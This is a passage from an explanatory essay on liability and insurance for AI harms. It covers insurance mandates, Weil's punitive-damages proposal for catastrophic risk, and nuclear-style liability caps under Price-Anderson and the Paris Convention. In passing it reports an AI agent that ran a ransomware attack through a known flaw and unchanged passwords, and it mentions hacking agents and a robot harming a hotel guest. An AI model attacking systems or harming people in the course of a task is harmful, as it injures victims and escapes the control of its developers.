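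A mandate would also have to specify what the policy covers. Otherwise a developer could comply by buying a policy with a broad AI exclusion. Car insurance offers a model. In *Nationwide Mutual v. Roberts* (1964), a driver had deliberately hit a man with his car. The North Carolina Supreme Court made the insurer pay because the state requires car insurance mainly to compensate innocent victims. A similar rule for AI would let the hotel guest collect up to the required minimum, regardless of what the robot was trying to do or what the company expected. The law could then let the insurer recover the money from a company that had acted deliberately.

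Some losses would be too large for any company or insurer to pay. Weil proposes using punitive damages to make developers account for those risks. Suppose a test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 million in damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, after which nobody could collect. The average uncollectable loss is $100 million per test. To make the developer bear that cost, courts would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages each time the smaller accident happened ($100 million divided by its 1 in 100 chance).

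Weil would allow such awards only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Better containment of hacking agents would probably qualify, because it could prevent both a break-in at one company and a much wider attack.

Juries usually award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would weaken the link between punishment and state of mind. It would also face a constitutional obstacle, because the US Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example is 1,000 times the compensation.

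### A nuclear-style scheme

Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s. No insurer would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear accident, as Artzt and deVadoss recount in *Agentic AI and the law*, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). *Catastrophic Liability* considers nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines.

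The Paris Convention, a treaty mostly among European countries, divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the layers as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. The plant's operator is liable without proof of fault, so victims don't have to show what anyone intended or should have foreseen.

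Layers like these would suit AI losses that hit many companies at once. Artzt and deVadoss point out that insurance depends on losses being largely independent, but an AI agent can easily repeat an attack on thousands of systems with the same weakness. They describe a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig reported in July 2026 and attributed entirely to an AI agent. The agent got in through a known flaw and unchanged passwords, both of which are common.

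A cap would protect developers from the largest losses, while Weil's punitive damages would charge them for risking those losses. The cap makes more sense if the main goal is to keep the industry in business and guarantee victims some compensation, and Weil's approach if it is to make developers more careful.

Either way, legislators who copied the nuclear model would have to decide which events the law covers. A nuclear incident involves radioactive material, which investigators can detect. AI can cause almost any kind of harm, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". If legislators defined an incident as harm from unintended AI behavior, courts would again have to decide whose intentions matter. Requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage would avoid that question, but it would exclude the hotel guest's fall and probably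 the attack on Hugging Face.
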